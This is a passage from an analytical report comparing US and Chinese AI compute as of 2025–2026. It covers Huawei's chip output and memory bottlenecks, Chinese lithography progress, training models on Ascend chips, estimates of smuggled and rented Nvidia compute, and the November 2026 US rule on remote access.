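| Five largest US owners and all Chinese owners, end of 2025 | 14 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

The faster rate is probably better for looking back, because it covers the years in question. How long China will need to reach today's US level depends on how fast Chinese compute grows. If it only doubled each year, making up a tenfold difference would take 3.3 years, and US compute would have grown further by then.

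These years of accumulating chips don't translate directly into years of AI progress. According to Anthropic, Chinese models were only several months behind in 2026. The formula leaves out better algorithms and copying, and it treats every H100e as equally useful.

The length of China's lag in years also depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times, because newer chips have better memory and communication. At that rate, a tenfold gap in the capacity to run agents would be a lag of only a year and a half, but the gap may not be tenfold.

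### Why national totals mislead

No developer in either country has all of its country's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly as much as all of China had, not counting China's rented compute. This was 10 to 15 percent of the compute operating worldwide, and the five US developers with the most compute together probably had less than half of the worldwide total.

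The gap between the leading developers may therefore be smaller than the gap between the countries. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity, according to Everlyn and colleagues. If it also had a fifth of China's roughly two million H100e, it would have had about 400,000, a quarter of OpenAI's total, not counting any compute it rented abroad. This estimate is rough, and OpenAI has been growing quickly, but a fourfold gap is much less daunting than a tenfold one. The Chinese government could narrow the gap further by pooling the country's chips in one project.

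Some Chinese compute has also sat idle. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* reports that many firms that rushed into training large models in 2023 had stopped making new ones by 2024, before there were enough users to keep the chips busy.

Corvino estimates that more than three-quarters of the 558,000 H100e in use serve users. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, but TechNode (2026) reports that the company wants them for inference and has no current plans to train on them. American totals also overstate the compute available for any one training run. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and three companies share Colossus 2, so even the largest site may not be devoted to one training job.

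Training is also harder when the chips are in different places or of different kinds. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so one slow chip or connection can hold up the rest. A company with Nvidia chips in one city and Huawei chips in another could run separate experiments on each, but it would struggle to train one large model across both. It would also have to write and maintain software for two kinds of chip.

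This is why Corvino thinks China could have plenty of compute for serving users but still too little for training. Its best training chips are Nvidia's H800s and smuggled Blackwells, the generation after the H100. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. But some may already be training on Chinese chips. The operator of Bayin Ulanqab says the campus is used for training, and Epoch AI thinks its chips are all Huawei 910Cs.

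## Whether China can make enough chips itself

China probably cannot make enough AI chips to close the gap before 2030. Huawei makes about four-fifths of China's home-grown AI compute. Epoch AI expects it to produce the equivalent of about 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, compared with 23 million from Nvidia. If Chinese developers could get no foreign chips, China's share of the world's compute would fall well below its current level of about a tenth.

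### How China makes an AI chip

An AI chip does its arithmetic on one or more pieces of silicon called logic dies. A factory makes them with a lithography machine, which uses light to copy a circuit pattern from a mask onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. In 2019 the United States pushed the Netherlands to block a sale to China, and export controls have kept EUV machines out of China since.

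Chinese factories use the previous generation of machines, called immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), which focus light through a layer of water. To print details too fine for a single exposure, they expose the same layer of the chip several times, which is slower and more expensive. This lets them make "7-nanometre" chips, a generation that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, began producing in 2018. TSMC now makes 2-nanometre chips. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), and can still buy some models under Dutch controls. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to ASML machines that Chinese firms stockpiled before the restrictions.

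SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes logic dies for Huawei. US rules stop TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese firms, but Epoch AI reports that Huawei got about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company in 2024. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell.

SMIC also struggles to make large dies. One defect can ruin a die, so the share that work falls exponentially as their area grows. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei cut each die from about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C to about 400 in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. The 950 has half the H100's arithmetic speed and is slower than the 910C, which it replaces.

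The chip also needs HBM, which Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply to Nvidia. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the US restrictions of December 2024 took effect, but Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. The Information reported in *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* that CXMT, China's biggest memory maker, has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type. By October 2026, only 20 to 30 percent of its HBM3E output worked, according to Hess (2026), *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*.

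Packaging, which joins the logic and memory on a base with very dense wiring, is the stage of chipmaking where US controls constrain China least. Chinese firms have done this kind of work for foreign chipmakers for decades, and the controls don't cover most of the machines for cutting, aligning and bonding dies.

The finished chip also needs software that divides a job among thousands of processors and keeps them busy. Huawei's software, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA, which leading AI developers have tested to its limits and helped improve for much longer.

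### How many chips Huawei can make

Memory is the scarcest part, so Epoch AI estimated most of Huawei's 2026 output by adding up the memory Huawei could get from each source and calculating how many chips it would be enough for.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, more plentiful memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
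| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The total of 1.5 million chips matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of what Huawei expected to ship. The match gives the total only limited support, because Epoch AI took the 750,000 figure from a press report of Huawei's plans rather than deriving it from memory supplies. Epoch AI also calls its smuggling figures highly speculative.

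Huawei is working around the shortage by selling the 950PR for processing prompts and saving its HBM for the 950DT. When a model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but is little affected by slow memory. It then writes the answer piece by piece, rereading its weights from memory for each piece, so slow memory slows this stage down a great deal.

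Only the 240,000 chips in the third row have Chinese HBM. They amount to about 120,000 H100e, or half a percent of Nvidia's output, and even that estimate may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without disclosing who made it.

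To project Huawei's output through 2028, Epoch AI assumed that Huawei would get HBM only from Chinese makers. It used SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT will raise the number of wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It also assumed that Huawei would get 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 percent as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, and that finishing a chip would take five months from starting the wafer. On these assumptions, Huawei would make about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

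The often-quoted result that Huawei will stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's output leaves out chips like the 950PR, whose memory China can make. Including them would raise the 2026 figure for chips with Chinese memory to about 500,000 H100 equivalents, or 2 percent of Nvidia's output. The assumptions about timing also cut the 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM by three quarters. But Epoch AI finds a gap of more than 20 times even at the extremes of its confidence intervals.

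In December 2025 McGuire reached a similar conclusion with a simpler method, multiplying the performance figures in Huawei's and Nvidia's roadmaps by assumed numbers of chips. His middle case had Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027, and his high case doubled those numbers. Even in the high case, the total computing power of Huawei's chips fell from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, which matches McGuire's high case and is four times what the US Commerce Department predicted that June. So outsiders have underestimated how many chips Huawei can make, but its share has stayed at about 4 percent because Nvidia has also grown quickly.

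Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 is much rougher and deliberately optimistic. It assumes that Chinese memory makers will start 2 million wafers a month by the end of that year, although some analysts expect 1.4 million, and use 30 percent of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. The estimate also assumes that SMIC can supply enough logic dies and that a chip with no published specifications will be eight times as fast as the 950. Under these assumptions, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

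Even so, 12 to 18 million H100e is roughly as much compute as the whole world had in January 2026. If decisive AI needs a fixed amount of compute, as in Huang's threshold argument, Chinese factories might supply it around 2030. But China would still be far behind if decisive AI needs as much compute as the leaders are using by then.

### Why memory binds first and chip performance later

Epoch AI compares Nvidia and Huawei by how much working HBM each company gets and how much arithmetic its chips do per gigabyte of it. In 2026 Nvidia gets about 73 times as much HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia's chips nearly 200 times as much total computing power.

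By 2028 CXMT should be making much more HBM and discarding less of it, so Nvidia's lead over Huawei in memory should shrink to 11 times. But Nvidia's chips will by then do about nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte as Huawei's, which leaves a total compute gap of about 100 times. Even with as much HBM as Nvidia, Huawei would produce only about a ninth of the compute. Huawei could put more logic beside each gigabyte of memory, but SMIC might then be unable to make enough dies.

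Chip performance is hard to improve without EUV. A designer can make transistors smaller, make dies larger or put more dies in one package, and these gains multiply. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only 20 percent, but Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations. Most of the improvement therefore has to come from bigger dies and packages, which are more likely to contain a fault. Nvidia is also enlarging its packages, and its transistors are twice as dense. Nvidia's B200 came out in late 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's first chip with similar performance in late 2028.

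Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. By that measure, Chinese HBM would allow Huawei to ship about 3 percent as much as Nvidia in 2028, instead of 1 percent. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model can write its answers, so Huawei is at less of a disadvantage when running models than when training them.

### Joining thousands of weaker chips

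Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them into one machine. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 chips in one rack. According to Liao's *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, the Huawei machine does about 300 million billion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, compared with 180 million billion for Nvidia's, and has three and a half times the memory. It also draws 559 kilowatts to Nvidia's 145, so it uses more than twice as much electricity for the same work. Liao, who is sympathetic to Huawei's approach, argues that the company only needs to build a system that China can obtain and keep improving, even if it isn't the world's best.

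In Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. This won't be possible in Huawei's next machine, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which will have 8,192 chips, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods. Data travelling between distant chips will have to pass through several shared links, any of which could be congested, so the machine will work well only if the software keeps most traffic between neighbouring chips.

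Mixture-of-experts models suit this design. Such a model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. A developer can spread the experts over many chips, so that each chip stores and runs less of the model. The chips exchange many messages, but most are tiny, so slower links matter less.

Linking chips can therefore offset their low speed and limited memory, though it takes more electricity and cabling and leads to more breakdowns. It cannot increase the total amount of compute. The 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill 39 SuperPoDs, which together would have about 160,000 H100e, roughly a ninth of the compute at Colossus 2.

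### Stacked logic in 2030

For the 2030s, Huawei is betting on LogicFolding, its name for stacking one layer of logic on top of another. Two layers could fit almost twice as many of SMIC's transistors in the same area, and signals would travel shorter distances. Huawei used the method on part of its 2026 phone chip and reported 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre. It plans to keep practising on phone chips until 2030, when it intends to stack the logic in an AI chip, the Ascend 990.

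AI chips are much harder to stack because their dies are larger. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone die. If 70 percent of these dies work, the same density of defects would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies working. If the dies were stacked in pairs without being tested first, about half of the phone pairs would work, but only one or two in a hundred of the larger pairs would.

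That comparison is a little unfair to Huawei. The Ascend 950's dies are 400 square millimetres, and at that size the same formula gives a yield of 35 percent for single dies and 12 percent for pairs. A factory can also avoid wasting good dies on bad ones by testing them before pairing them. Heat may be harder to deal with, since a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an AI chip draws hundreds.

Huawei chose to stack logic, and it can still buy most of the tools for that. Export controls are a bigger obstacle to stacking three or more layers, which Huawei needs to do to reach its 2031 target of matching the density of a 1.4-nanometre chip. Nvidia also plans to stack logic, reportedly in 2028, using a much denser TSMC process.

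### Training on Chinese chips

Chinese companies can train large models on Chinese chips, but it is slow and has not always worked. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help. Even with their help, DeepSeek could not complete a training run, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, had more success. In 2026 it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (another word for weights), on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, worked out what this would have taken. LongCat is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 48 billion parameters at a time, and Meituan trained it on about 35 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A standard rule puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token:

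6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

Meituan said the chips it used to train LongCat had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which suggests they were Huawei's old Ascend 910B or something similar. Meituan did not publish how long the training took or how efficiently the chips ran. If they ran at 30 percent of their rated speed, as Huawei has reported for a smaller run, the training would have taken about 33 days, including an allowance for breakdowns. Meituan says it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model. LongCat is competent, comparable to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but well below the frontier.

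In April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of V4, which it had optimised for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that Ascend chips had done some of the training. But this could mean fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which come after the expensive first stage, pre-training. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that the open-source project vLLM Ascend supports V4-Pro on several Huawei systems. This shows that Huawei's chips can run the finished model, which is much easier than pre-training it.

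In a transcript leaked online in July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham found that four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference but estimated eight or ten to one for training, which would make the 16,000 chips equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 of Nvidia's for a training run. The Huawei chips could probably serve all of DeepSeek's users and do much of the later-stage training.

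Tech Buzz China and Cunningham also estimated that pre-training Kimi K3, a much stronger model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming it used as much data as LongCat. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do this in about 49 days, though it might take from 33 to 146. The same number of Nvidia GB300s would need about five days. The final run may be only a fifth of the project's total compute, because developers also have to test designs and data. They concluded that 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the 950 class could support the whole project if the developer had them for much of a year.

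Huawei's expected 2026 output of 950DTs would be enough for a few projects of that size if developers did not also want the chips for serving users. A model that needed ten times as much compute would take 50,000 of these chips about 16 months to train. Finishing in 49 days would take 500,000 chips, more than Huawei will make all year. If frontier training runs keep growing about fourfold a year, they will be ten times larger in less than two years. So Huawei can make enough chips to train models like K3, but it would have to increase its output very quickly to keep up with the frontier.

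### Do the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Some critics say US export controls defeat their own purpose by forcing China to build the industry it lacks. Chinese chip factories bought 35 percent of their equipment from Chinese firms in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Since the end of 2025, Beijing has required the factories to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese firms.

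The US rule of November 2026 on rented compute increased the pressure on Chinese firms to use home-grown chips. Data centres abroad had supplied about 30 percent of these firms' AI compute, according to an estimate in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Tencent said its next generation of models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its data centre plans. Nvidia had also stopped shipping H200s to China. Kok and colleagues report that Chinese firms once saw home-grown chips as a back-up but now treat them as a priority.

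Software may benefit soonest, because the more Chinese developers use Ascend chips, the more faults they find in Huawei's CANN software for Huawei to fix. Epoch AI thinks this could make Huawei's chips improve faster than their specifications suggest, though developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

It is unclear how much of the move to Chinese chips the export controls cause. Observers quoted in the state-run Global Times call the move irreversible whether Washington tightens its controls or relaxes them (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Beijing also has its own reasons for wanting Chinese chips, and it reportedly withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter the mainland from Hong Kong.

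Demand also cannot increase chip output when the factories are full. SMIC ran at 97.3 percent of capacity in the third quarter of 2026 and added less than 2 percent to that capacity during the quarter, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). These figures cover all of SMIC's products, including many older chips, so they are weak evidence about its most advanced lines. Waiting times are better evidence, and an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues says buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

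New chip factories need machines, and China's toolmakers are weakest in lithography. They had only 18 percent of the domestic lithography market, mostly in machines for older chips and packaging. In March 2026, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of three other Chinese chip companies called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

The objection is more convincing for the 2030s. Chinese factories showed little interest in Chinese lithography machines while they could buy ASML's, which are faster and waste fewer wafers. Toolmakers improve their machines by seeing them used in real production, so the export controls that cut off ASML's machines may have given Chinese toolmakers the customers they needed.

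### China's own lithography machines

In July 2026 the Chinese state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna delivered its first five immersion DUV lithography machines, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). The company plans about 20 for 2027, while ASML delivers roughly 130 in a typical year. The machines reportedly print 28-nanometre features in one exposure and could reach 7 nanometres with several exposures. Chipmakers are still testing them, and many of their critical parts come from Japan, which could cut off the supply.

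A month before that delivery, Low and colleagues forecast that Chinese machines would be making 7-nanometre chips on a large commercial scale by about the mid-2030s, based on how long ASML had taken. They said to watch for machines entering working factories, so the delivery may justify a somewhat earlier date, though five machines on trial are still far from large-scale production.

EUV is much further off. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it said was 90 percent Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li 2026) reports that it produced 15 watts, while ASML's machines use about 600. The company promises a commercial version in three to five years, but a light source is only one part of a lithography machine. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo 2026) doubt that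 China can build a viable machine within a decade. One suggests that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that controls are pointless.

A government project in Shenzhen, coordinated by Huawei, is further along. In early 2025 it completed a prototype that produces EUV light and was reportedly built with parts from older ASML machines. As of August 2026 the prototype had not printed a pattern on a wafer. Beijing wants it to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

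Mass production can also come years after the first working chips. ASML shipped its first EUV machines to researchers in 2006, but commercial production with its machines began only in 2019. Low and colleagues add a gap of 12 to 14 years to the date of the Shenzhen prototype and estimate that commercial production with Chinese EUV machines would begin between 2037 and 2039.

China could move faster than ASML did because it knows which approach worked, has hired former ASML engineers and can take apart the machines it already owns. AI may also help with software, simulation and experiments, but Low and colleagues are very unsure how much. But ASML had suppliers that already led the world in lasers and optics, while Chinese firms make less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive chemicals that even some DUV machines need.

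In the meantime, China depends on the ASML machines it already has. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would ban companies from servicing those machines at five Chinese firms, including SMIC and CXMT. If it passed and the Netherlands and Japan cooperated, China's output of advanced chips could fall before its own machines were ready.

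## Foreign chips bought, smuggled and rented

About 70 percent of the compute that Chinese firms could use at the end of 2025 came from foreign chips. The firms had bought some legally, smuggled others past export controls and rented the rest in data centres abroad. Smuggling and renting together cut the US advantage in compute from about elevenfold to about fivefold. In November 2026 the US government acted against renting, and Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

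### Legal purchases

Until October 2022 Chinese firms could buy Nvidia's best chips. ChinaTalk estimates that they bought about 198,000 A100s, which amount to only 62,000 H100e. They then bought the weaker versions that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates of about a million legal deliveries in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s, but the number of chips overstates how much compute China got. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts almost $18 billion of H20s imported by China before the US government restricted them in April 2025, which amount to about 220,000 H100e.

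An H200 counts as a full H100e, so large sales of it would have made much more difference. The US government set limits when it began considering licences in January 2026. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, an exporter could send China and Macau no more than half as many of a given chip as it shipped to US customers. The buyers also had to stop banned parties from using the chips remotely. Licences reportedly allowed each customer at most 75,000 chips, according to King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

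McGuire's estimate of what three million H200s would do for China assumed far larger sales. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had split the chips equally, each would have received 750,000, enough by McGuire's estimate to build a data centre about three times as powerful as the largest one running in December 2025. Under the reported cap, Nvidia would have needed 40 customers to sell three million.

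Beijing also kept out chips that Washington was willing to sell. It reportedly held up 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which would have added about two-thirds as much compute as Huawei is expected to produce in all of 2026. When China earlier refused to import H20s, McGuire thought this was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. But Beijing then held up the better chips too, so it probably cares more about keeping customers for Chinese chipmakers.

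In March 2026 Huang said that Nvidia was restarting production of H200s for China (Gerut, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, 2026). By November 19 the company was "no longer shipping" them, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

A scandal at Nvidia had made such sales much harder to defend. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 after press reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former senior executive of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. The Associated Press could not confirm the reports about his private life (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, 2026). US officials reportedly suspected that Alice Huang was a Chinese spy, recruited partly to influence Nvidia's sales to China. Megaspeed says that she left in 2025 and that outside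 lawyers are leading an internal investigation (PBS News, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe*, 2026).

Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23. President Trump said there was "no reason to believe" that his return endangered national security, according to *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026). The US government had blacklisted Megaspeed, and Nvidia's board had created a committee to oversee security risks and export-control compliance. China has lost its most influential American advocate for chip sales, at least for now, though none of this shows that Nvidia helped anyone smuggle chips.

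### Estimating what smugglers moved

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the compute in the country. Its 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

A smuggler has to get chips out of the legal supply chain and then sell them in China, where selling them is legal. Epoch AI made two separate estimates of smuggling, one based on each step.

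For the first estimate, it listed public allegations from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 280,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of this. One involves the American server maker Super Micro. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors accused three people connected to the company of conspiring to smuggle servers worth $2.5 billion. According to the indictment, a front company ordered far more servers than it could store or use, and brokers sent most of them on to China. But the indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers that reached China.

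Megaspeed, the other large case, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces who owns Megaspeed and also identifies Chinese universities as a likely destination for restricted chips.

Epoch AI then discounted doubtful allegations and scaled up the total to allow for undetected smuggling. In a rough version of the calculation, three-quarters of the Super Micro servers, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all of the smaller cases add up to about 190,000 H100e. If 80 percent of the reporting is accurate, that falls to about 150,000. If investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true figure is four times that, or about 600,000. Epoch AI's simulation, which varied each of these numbers, gave a median of 530,000.

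The result depends mostly on the detection rate. The rough calculation gives 190,000 at a rate of 80 percent and 1.5 million at 10 percent, which covers almost all of Epoch AI's range for this method. Epoch AI's central rate of 25 percent is an educated guess, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Epoch AI made its second estimate by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters in 2024 had found roughly 70 to 100 sellers. Many had only dozens of chips a month, but one described an order for 2,000. This method gave a median of 700,000 H100e, with an even wider range.

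Epoch AI gave more weight to the lower estimate when it combined the two, but the combined median was still close to the higher estimate because both distributions have a long tail of very large values. Combining them also narrowed the range. However, the two methods probably count some of the same servers, so the real uncertainty may be wider than the published range.

Other estimates give only limited support because they are not independent. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, concluded that smugglers moved tens to hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024. Epoch AI took much of its second method from CNAS, and ChinaTalk also started from the CNAS estimate to reach its lower figure of about 450,000 H100e.

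### What the trade records show

Customs records can point to smuggling even when no one is caught. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. Smugglers have to deceive Malaysian customs but have little reason to deceive Chinese customs. In October 2026, for example, Malaysia seized $12.2 million of AI servers declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). At the price of the Super Micro servers, the $3.2 billion gap would amount to about 180,000 H100e.

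The gap could also have innocent causes. Exporting countries record where they ship goods, while China records where the goods originally came from. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to Hong Kong and a dealer there sells it on to the mainland, Malaysia's and China's records will disagree. Many servers also contain no AI chips.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If these are all H100s, which use about 1.4 kilowatts each including the server and cooling, that is 1.1 million H100e. If they are all Blackwells running as efficiently as those at Colossus 2, it is 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, which probably explains some of the difference.

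SemiAnalysis relies partly on private data that outsiders cannot check. Its public evidence is that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan records exporting to China. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that the two governments record different things, and that the customs category includes ordinary servers. But they point out that servers from Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price that only AI servers reach.

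The prices are good evidence that many of these machines contained AI chips, but weaker evidence that the shipments were illegal, because a licensed H200 made in Taiwan and tested in the United States would also appear in China's records as Taiwanese and be missing from Taiwan's. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. If all of it were smuggled chips at Super Micro's prices, it would amount to about 620,000 H100e, nearly equal to Epoch AI's median estimate for the whole period before 2026.

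### Renting chips abroad

US rules stopped Chinese firms from buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but until November 2026 the firms could generally rent as many as they could afford, so they did not need to smuggle chips to use them. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build models there and take them home (Fortune, 2025).

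The advisory firm Hutong Research estimates that rented compute made up about 30 percent of Chinese firms' total in late 2026. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress (IFP) projected that rented compute would grow from about one million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, according to Kok and colleagues. That would have been about a third of China's total.

These figures are uncertain because cloud companies do not publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. King set a lower limit of 670,000 H100e from reported deals, and an upper limit of 9 million by counting all the compute left on the world's rental market after US developers had taken theirs. King considers the lower figure much more likely. ChinaTalk estimated just over a million for the end of 2025, and IFP expected about the same a year later. Chinese firms were rushing to rent more, so at least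 one of those two estimates is probably wrong.

### The rule of November 2026

Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre abroad that they know will provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The rule applies to compute for any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, so it includes a Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary.

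Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several linked ones. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million of these units with about 50,000 H100s, so 12 million is about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of their rated speed, that many would need about two and a half years to pre-train a model like Kimi K3.

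The rule also applies when a data centre that already has the chips starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

To curb smuggling, the rule also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to most customers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts chips for companies with a US headquarters or a US parent, subject to reporting requirements. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter controls.

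Chinese firms still have several ways to get compute abroad. An exemption lets them rent it for commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and shopping sites. ByteDance has an obvious use for this exemption, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether its chips were training a recommender or a language model. Chinese firms can also use many small, unlinked data centres, each below the threshold, although these suit serving users better than training models. Nanos and colleagues add that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad.

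The rule could also change, since the bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027. The bureau can grant licences, and enforcement depends on suppliers finding out who ultimately controls their customers. Chinese firms can hide their control behind shell companies.

Suppliers and lenders reacted within weeks. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers they had already ordered. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. At Super Micro's prices, the loan would have bought about 27,000 H100e.

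Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China". He warned of slower model development, and Alibaba warned of smaller data centre plans. Both warnings are fairly credible, because the companies had good reason to reassure investors. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent from larger Chinese rivals. Moonshot makes Kimi K3, so the rule could hurt one of China's strongest developers more than its richest ones.

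### How much the three channels change the ratio

The table adds up the compute available to Chinese firms at the end of 2025, in millions of H100e. The figures for Chinese-made and legally imported chips come from ChinaTalk, and those for smuggled chips come from Epoch AI. For renting, the low case uses King's lower limit, the middle case uses ChinaTalk's estimate, and the high case doubles that estimate. The United States had about 14.4 million H100e, or 72 percent of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide.

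| Source of compute | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.60 |
| Rented abroad | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Total | 2.3 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| US compute as a multiple of China's | 6.2 | 4.8 | 2.9 |

With only Chinese-made chips and legal imports, China would have had about 1.4 million H100e, and the US would have had 10.6 times as much. Smuggling and renting more than halved that ratio in the middle case. The high case is unlikely because both estimates would have to be far too low. The table also slightly overstates China's relative position, since US developers use data centres abroad too.

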